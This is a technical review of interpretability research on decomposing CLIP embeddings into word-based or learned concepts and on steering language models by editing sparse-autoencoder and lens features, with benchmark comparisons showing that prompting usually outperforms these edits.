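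Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is non-semantic detail, such as lighting and camera position. In their view, CLIP encodes these details too, contrary to the second condition, and a dictionary of concepts should leave them out. Some of their results don't fully fit this explanation. The decompositions include "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw", so the dictionary has words for a few photographic details. Adding ImageNet's class names to the dictionary also raised accuracy on ImageNet considerably. Many of those classes are animals such as the red-breasted merganser, which no common one- or two-word phrase describes. At least some of the missing part was therefore meaning that the vocabulary had no word for.

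Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* that any fixed vocabulary causes reconstruction errors if it doesn't match the concepts the model uses. Their method instead learns orthogonal directions from the image embeddings and rotates them so that each image loads heavily on only a few. This reconstructs the embeddings better, but unlike SpLiCE's words, the directions have to be named separately. An algorithm names each direction by picking, from a pool of text descriptions, the ones whose embeddings lie furthest along it.

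A third explanation is the modality gap. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, argue that image and text embeddings have different geometries, so no sum of word vectors can fully rebuild an image embedding. Their method, GRACE, keeps a vocabulary of words but learns a rotation that moves all the word vectors together into a region better suited to images, without changing the angles between them. Training aims to keep similar images similar after reconstruction and to make each rebuilt embedding closest to its own original, which is less strict than requiring exact reconstruction. The method needs a training stage, and its vector for "dog" is no longer exactly the one that CLIP's text encoder produced. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) also cites several studies in which a smaller gap didn't lead to better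 performance.

These explanations are compatible, and the published results don't show how much each contributes. To compare them, researchers could subtract the rebuilt embedding from the original and train classifiers on the remainder. If the classifiers could identify bird species but not lighting, the vocabulary would be the main problem.

Using words as the concepts brings other limits. CLIP's embeddings barely reflect negation. Even after centring, a word and the same word preceded by "not" had an average cosine similarity of 0.61. The lists are mostly nouns, and the few verbs and adjectives that appear have small weights. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that nouns already carry much of this information (for example, "lemon" implies "yellow" and "fruit"), but they haven't tested this. Concepts that need three or more words are absent unless a user adds them. A weighted sum also has no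 word order, so a list containing "dog", "man" and "bite" doesn't show who bit whom.

### Dictionaries learned from the model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids the problem of missing vocabulary by learning its dictionary from the embeddings, but the modality gap reappears in its features. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (2025) reports that most features of SAEs trained on CLIP and three similar models are active almost only for images or almost only for text. Many of these features still seem to have a counterpart in the other modality that points in a related direction.

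In *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) measured how this split affects zero-shot classification. They classified images using the SAE's feature values, without rebuilding the embeddings. With 32 active features per input, a standard SAE scored 0.30 on ImageNet, against 0.69 for CLIP. These figures aren't comparable with SpLiCE's, which come from rebuilt embeddings, but they show how little the features for an image overlap with those for its class name.

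The split also leads to wrong labels, because the usual way to name a feature is to find the word whose text embedding is closest to it. When Kaushik and colleagues used a standard SAE to explain a classifier for blonde hair, the leading concepts included "cactus" and "heron". Their remedy is to train on image-caption pairs with a penalty on the two lists of feature values, u for the image and v for the caption:

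Σᵢ √(uᵢ² + vᵢ²)

If an image and its caption each activate one feature at strength 1, the penalty is √2 when the features are the same and 2 when they are different, so the SAE learns to use the same features for both. This penalty and a second change to the training raised the ImageNet score to 0.37, but most of the gap to CLIP remained. The two changes also gave sensible names for the blonde-hair classifier, such as "blonde woman".

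*CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) can show where in an image a concept appears, whereas SpLiCE gives one list for the whole image. CFM divides the image into 196 patches and finds about 12 active features in each, out of 8,192. A linear classifier on these features reached 78.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for one on CLIP's own embeddings and 79.5% for the best concept bottleneck model in the comparison.

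CFM's names for its features are still guesses, although its vocabulary is larger than SpLiCE's and partly built from SpLiCE's. CFM labeled a feature for baked potatoes "Inspiron", a laptop brand, until the researchers added the vector of the feature's parent concept, "potatoes", before looking for the nearest word. In another test, a language model judged whether the ten leading concepts were present in each image. CFM's concepts beat randomly drawn ones by 42.8 percentage points, compared with 26.2 and 20.4 for two earlier SAE methods.

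It is also unclear which learned dictionary to trust. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) point out in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that small changes in an SAE's training can produce very different dictionaries that reconstruct about equally well. They treat concept bottleneck models and SAEs as two ways of choosing a cone, which is the set of all vectors that can be built from a dictionary with non-negative weights. SpLiCE's dictionary also defines such a cone. Rocchi and colleagues then checked whether the SAE's cone contained the concepts of a bottleneck model trained on human labels.

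In one of these tests, on a vision transformer and ImageNet, an untrained SAE with random vectors covered 91% of the human concepts by this measure, while a trained one covered 1%. Yet the trained SAE's features predicted the human concept scores better, with an R² of 0.76 against 0.20. Rocchi and colleagues didn't test CLIP, but their result resembles SpLiCE's with random dictionaries, since in both cases the ability to rebuild a vector was poor evidence that the dictionary was meaningful.

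People also find CLIP's features harder to interpret than those of some older models. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed 377 participants examples of SAE features from six vision models and asked them to click where a feature would appear in a new image. CLIP's features scored 79.7, compared with 86 for a conventional classifier of the same size and 50 for chance. Participants agreed less with each other when they described CLIP's features in words.

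*Sparse CLIP* (2026) trains CLIP from the start to produce sparse, non-negative embeddings. This removes the need for a separate decomposition, but it can't explain a model that is already in use. SpLiCE works on existing models without any training and uses the same dictionary every time, which makes it convenient for comparisons. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) uses SpLiCE to compare the words behind CLIP's text prompts before and after an optimiser has tuned them.

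## Can features found inside a language model be used to change what it writes?

SpLiCE lets a user delete "glasses" from an image embedding and check whether a classifier still detects them. In a 2024 preprint, Bhalla and colleagues made this kind of edit their main test for explanations of language models.

Researchers often justify interpretability as a way to control models, but most of the evidence for this came from striking individual cases. The best known is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one feature. Researchers also had reason to doubt that such cases would generalise, because the features that best predict a behaviour are not always the ones that change it.

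### Encode, edit, decode

Interpretability methods give their explanations in different forms, so Bhalla and colleagues fitted four of them into one scheme:

z = f(x)

z′ = Edit(z)

x̂′ = g(z′)

The encoder f turns an embedding x into a list of feature values z. The researcher changes a value, and the decoder g turns the edited list back into an embedding, which replaces the original inside the model. The methods differ in what their features are:

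- The logit lens multiplies the embedding by the model's output matrix, which the model normally uses after its last layer to score every token in its vocabulary. Each feature is a token.
- The tuned lens does the same after a learned linear transformation.
- An SAE has learned features, which someone labels afterwards.
- A linear probe is a classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one concept.

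For comparison, they also tested steering vectors. A steering vector is the average embedding of sentences that contain a concept minus the average embedding of sentences that don't. Intervening with a probe or a steering vector v means adding αv to the embedding, where α sets the strength.

SAEs come with a decoder but the lenses don't, so Bhalla and colleagues used the pseudoinverse of the output matrix as the lenses' decoder. The output matrix turns an embedding of a few thousand numbers into tens or hundreds of thousands of token scores, so it has no ordinary inverse, and most edited lists of scores don't correspond exactly to any embedding. The pseudoinverse returns the embedding whose scores are closest to the edited list by total squared error.

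For the lenses and SAEs, the edit sets the chosen feature to α times the largest value in the list. If the largest value is 12 and "coffee" has a value of 3, α = 1.5 raises "coffee" to 18, making it the largest.

With a lens, however, most of that change is lost in decoding. Gemma2-2b computes about 256,000 token scores from 2,304 numbers, so one score can't change on its own, and the pseudoinverse mostly preserves the unedited scores. Averaged over all tokens, at most 2,304/256,000, or 0.9%, of a requested change survives. At that rate, α = 1.5 would raise the score for "coffee" only from 3 to about 3.1. With α = 100, the requested score would be 1,200 and the resulting score about 14, just above the original maximum. This rough calculation fits the α values used in the experiments on Gemma2-2b, which ran from 100 to 230 for the logit lens but only from 1 to 5 for SAEs.

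The strength α therefore can't be compared across methods. Bhalla and colleagues instead compare edits by their normalised size, ‖x̂′ − x‖/‖x‖. A value of 0.5 means the change is half as long as the original embedding.

### Ten words and 210 prompts

The experiments used GPT-2 small, Gemma2-2b, Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b. The ten topics were beauty, chess, coffee, dogs, football, New York, pink, San Francisco, snow and yoga. The 210 prompts were open-ended, such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished", so that almost any topic could fit. Each model wrote 30 tokens per prompt, and an intervention succeeded if the topic word or phrase appeared.

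Another model, Llama3.1-8b, scored the coherence of the text. When people rated 100 outputs from each model, their ratings had correlations of 0.71 to 0.94 with the automatic scores. The researchers tried perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable a text is, but found it misleading because text that repeats one word over and over is highly predictable.

Strong edits made the text repetitive with every method. The logit lens and tuned lens offered the best compromise overall, succeeding about 50% and 60% of the time, respectively, while average coherence stayed within one point of normal. But prompting the model to talk about the topic did better than every method. This comparison leaves out GPT-2 small, which isn't trained to follow instructions.

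Results were less consistent for three harder topics: religion, gendered language and writing in French. Prompting again generally worked best, especially for French, and no other method worked reliably across models and topics. The logit lens couldn't be used for French because logit lens features are single tokens. One edit for religion produced a nonsensical question about whether the reader knew that the piano is "actually a Christian Muslim".

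When the researchers compared the directions of edits for the same topic, SAE edits were nearly at right angles to lens edits, even when both succeeded, and somewhat closer to edits made with probes and steering vectors. Bhalla and colleagues speculate that SAEs, probes and steering vectors mainly represent the text so far, while the lenses represent what comes next. Reconstruction error may explain part of the difference. Their SAE edits replace the whole embedding with a reconstruction. Even before any feature was changed, the reconstruction differed from the original by 0.38 times the original's length on Gemma2-2b and 1.64 times on GPT-2 small. That error has no obvious connection to the topic, so it probably makes the SAE edits look less similar in direction to the others.

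### What the test favours

Measuring an edit's success by counting words favors methods whose features are words. A lens edit for "coffee" moves the embedding in a direction that raises the output score of the token "coffee". Late in the network, this can produce the word even if the model wasn't representing anything about coffee. In GPT-2 small, lens edits of a fixed strength succeeded much more often in later layers. A successful lens edit is weaker evidence for the explanation than a successful SAE edit, because the lens direction comes from the output matrix.

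The count also includes some strange text. After an SAE edit for yoga, Gemma2-2b wrote that the coolest wildlife it had ever spotted was a yoga class in a tree. A strong logit-lens edit for San Francisco produced the painter Francisco Goya's name several times and then "Francisco" over and over.

SAEs had a further disadvantage because the researchers had to choose features by their public labels, so the results also depended on how accurate those labels were. On Gemma2-2b, the closest match for "football" was a feature for football and baseball, and the closest for "yoga" was a feature for instructions for poses. Bhalla and colleagues blame noisy labels for much of the SAEs' poor performance. For example, a feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes responded to beans.

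The researchers describe their tests as the "easiest of settings" and the results as a kind of upper bound. That bound seems fair given the topics and prompts tested, but SAEs with better-labelled features could exceed it. The models date from 2019 to 2024 and have at most 8 billion parameters, so the exact success rates are weak evidence about current frontier models.

### Does choosing better features help?

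Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested interventions on 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and also found that prompting worked better. They took the concepts from SAE feature labels, so every concept had a matching SAE feature, at least by label. The models answered ordinary instructions while the researchers intervened. A language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating reduces it sharply. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the overall score 0.

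Averaged over both models, prompting scored 0.894 and SAEs 0.165. LoReFT, a fine-tuning method that also edits embeddings, scored 0.741. ReFT-r1, the best of the methods Wu and colleagues class as steering, scored 0.543. It learns a direction from labelled examples and is trained both to detect the concept and to produce it. ReFT-r1 was also the only method that rivalled the lenses' success rate in the Harvard experiment, on Gemma2-2b. AxBench didn't include the lenses. Prompting's score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1's fell slightly.

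Wu and colleagues partly blame the SAE labels too. But when they used labelled examples to pick the SAE feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer an explanation. Some features mainly respond to patterns in the input, others mainly influence the output, and few do both strongly. One feature in their study was active on the word "primary". Turning it up a little did nothing, and turning it up a lot made the model repeat "school". Turning up a feature for hair, by contrast, made the model write a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair.

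To find output features, Arad and colleagues apply the logit lens to each feature's dictionary vector, which gives the 20 tokens it most promotes. They then raise the feature while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether any of those tokens becomes much more likely. Discarding features that fail this check improved the AxBench scores on Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
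|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, best filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which holds against the earlier SAE results. The gain over their own unfiltered runs is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. The filter removes the concepts whose features fail, while the prompting score covers all 500 concepts, so the table doesn't show that an SAE can steer towards any concept a user might choose. Because the filter relies on the logit lens, it selects SAE features that behave somewhat like lens features.

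Better labels can also help. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled SAE features using the tags on posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. A feature active in posts tagged "baseball" but rarely in others gets the label "baseball". They also tuned the strength of the edit for each feature separately. On Gemma-2-9B, the SAE edits came close to LoRA's AxBench score, and leaving out Arad and colleagues' output check made only a modest difference. Prompting still scored higher overall, but the gap mostly closed on the rating for including the concept, so the remaining difference is mostly in fluency and following instructions, which fits their description of feature steering as "controlled damage".

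Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting may be an unfair baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions. This doesn't matter to someone who just wants a story about coffee, but it matters more when the aim is to check a feature's label, since editing the feature can confirm what it does even when a prompt would have produced better text.

Researchers are still working out how to choose which features to edit. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best set to edit. An SAE may split one concept across several similar features, so editing those as well could be more effective.

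### Features that follow meaning instead of wording

An SAE's description of a sentence depends partly on the sentence's exact wording. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, a language model wrote 50 versions of each input with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, only 66% to 73% of the active features stayed the same, depending on the model and SAE. The features tracked individually never switched on or off, but these had the highest or lowest values, so the changes must have been among less extreme features. Deliberately chosen replacements change much more. Some change is reasonable, since synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing, but losing over a quarter of the features makes the full list of active features an unreliable summary of meaning.

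Bhalla and colleagues designed the group's Temporal SAEs to separate meaning from wording, because the topic of a passage usually persists from one word to the next while the grammar keeps changing. In a sentence about photosynthesis, a feature for plant biology should stay active throughout, but one for plural nouns should activate only on words like "plants".

A Temporal SAE reserves 20% of its 16,000 features for high-level information. Training requires these features to rebuild the embedding as well as they can on their own, and then requires all the features together to rebuild it. The low-level features therefore learn to supply what the high-level ones miss. This arrangement comes from an existing design, the Matryoshka SAE. The new part is a contrastive loss on the high-level features. If z_t is the list of high-level values at token t, and s is cosine similarity, the loss for text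 i includes

−log [ exp(s(z_t⁽ⁱ⁾, z_{t−1}⁽ⁱ⁾)) / Σⱼ exp(s(z_t⁽ⁱ⁾, z_{t−1}⁽ʲ⁾)) ]

where j runs over all the token pairs in the batch. CLIP's training loss has the same form, with an image and its caption in place of two neighbouring tokens. The loss falls when a token's high-level features resemble those of the token before it and differ from those of other pairs. Without the comparison to other pairs, the SAE could satisfy the loss by giving every token the same high-level features.

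On Gemma2-2b, the Temporal SAE explained 0.75 of the variance in the embeddings, the same as a Matryoshka SAE. To measure smoothness, the researchers took each active feature's largest change between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the embedding. Lower values are smoother, and the average was 0.10 for the Temporal SAE's high-level features and 0.15 for the Matryoshka SAE. Training directly encourages smoothness, so a separate test is more informative. In that test, simple classifiers identified the subject of exam questions more accurately from Temporal SAE features than from those of other SAEs, with little or no loss in identifying parts of speech. Automatically generated labels were equally accurate for both designs, at 0.83.

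Bhalla and colleagues tried steering Gemma2-2b with 30 features. Temporal SAEs gave a better trade-off between success and coherence than the team's Matryoshka SAE and the best public SAE for the same model, and they worked over a wider range of steering strengths. In one example, at the highest strength, steering with a Matryoshka feature for medical research produced a long string of digits, while steering with the corresponding Temporal feature still produced a plausible case report.

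The researchers compared Temporal SAEs only with other SAEs, so the results don't show whether the new design narrows the gap to prompting. The comparison with the public SAE is also uneven, because the judge graded each SAE's output against that SAE's label for the feature. For example, the Temporal SAE's label was "breastfeeding and milk", while the public SAE's was about milk and mastitis in dairy production, which is harder to satisfy. The researchers acknowledge that this may have lowered the public SAE's score.

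### Broader tests of an intervention

Success and coherence leave out several things that someone controlling a model would want to know. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, proposes six measurements:

- how close the behaviour comes to the target;
- whether the opposite edit reverses the effect;
- how the effect changes with strength;
- whether feedback can adjust the strength to reach a requested level;
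- how much the output changes on unrelated prompts;
- whether the edit works on new prompts.

The Harvard experiments varied the strength of the edits and measured success, but they didn't test reversal or feedback. Their coherence score measures whether an edit damages the text about coffee, not whether the same edit would change the answer to a question on another topic.

Accurately predicting the effects of edits also doesn't guarantee choosing good ones. In *ObserverBench*, Erramilli (2026) compared ways of estimating the effects of intervening on components of GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B. Estimates that included interactions between pairs of components predicted the effects of unseen interventions more accurately, but didn't always lead to better choices. Estimators trained to predict the loss from each action chose better, reducing that loss by 18.5% on GPT-2 small and 8.9% on Qwen2.5-7B.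 An edit with the right average effect can still be a poor choice if its effect varies too much between prompts.
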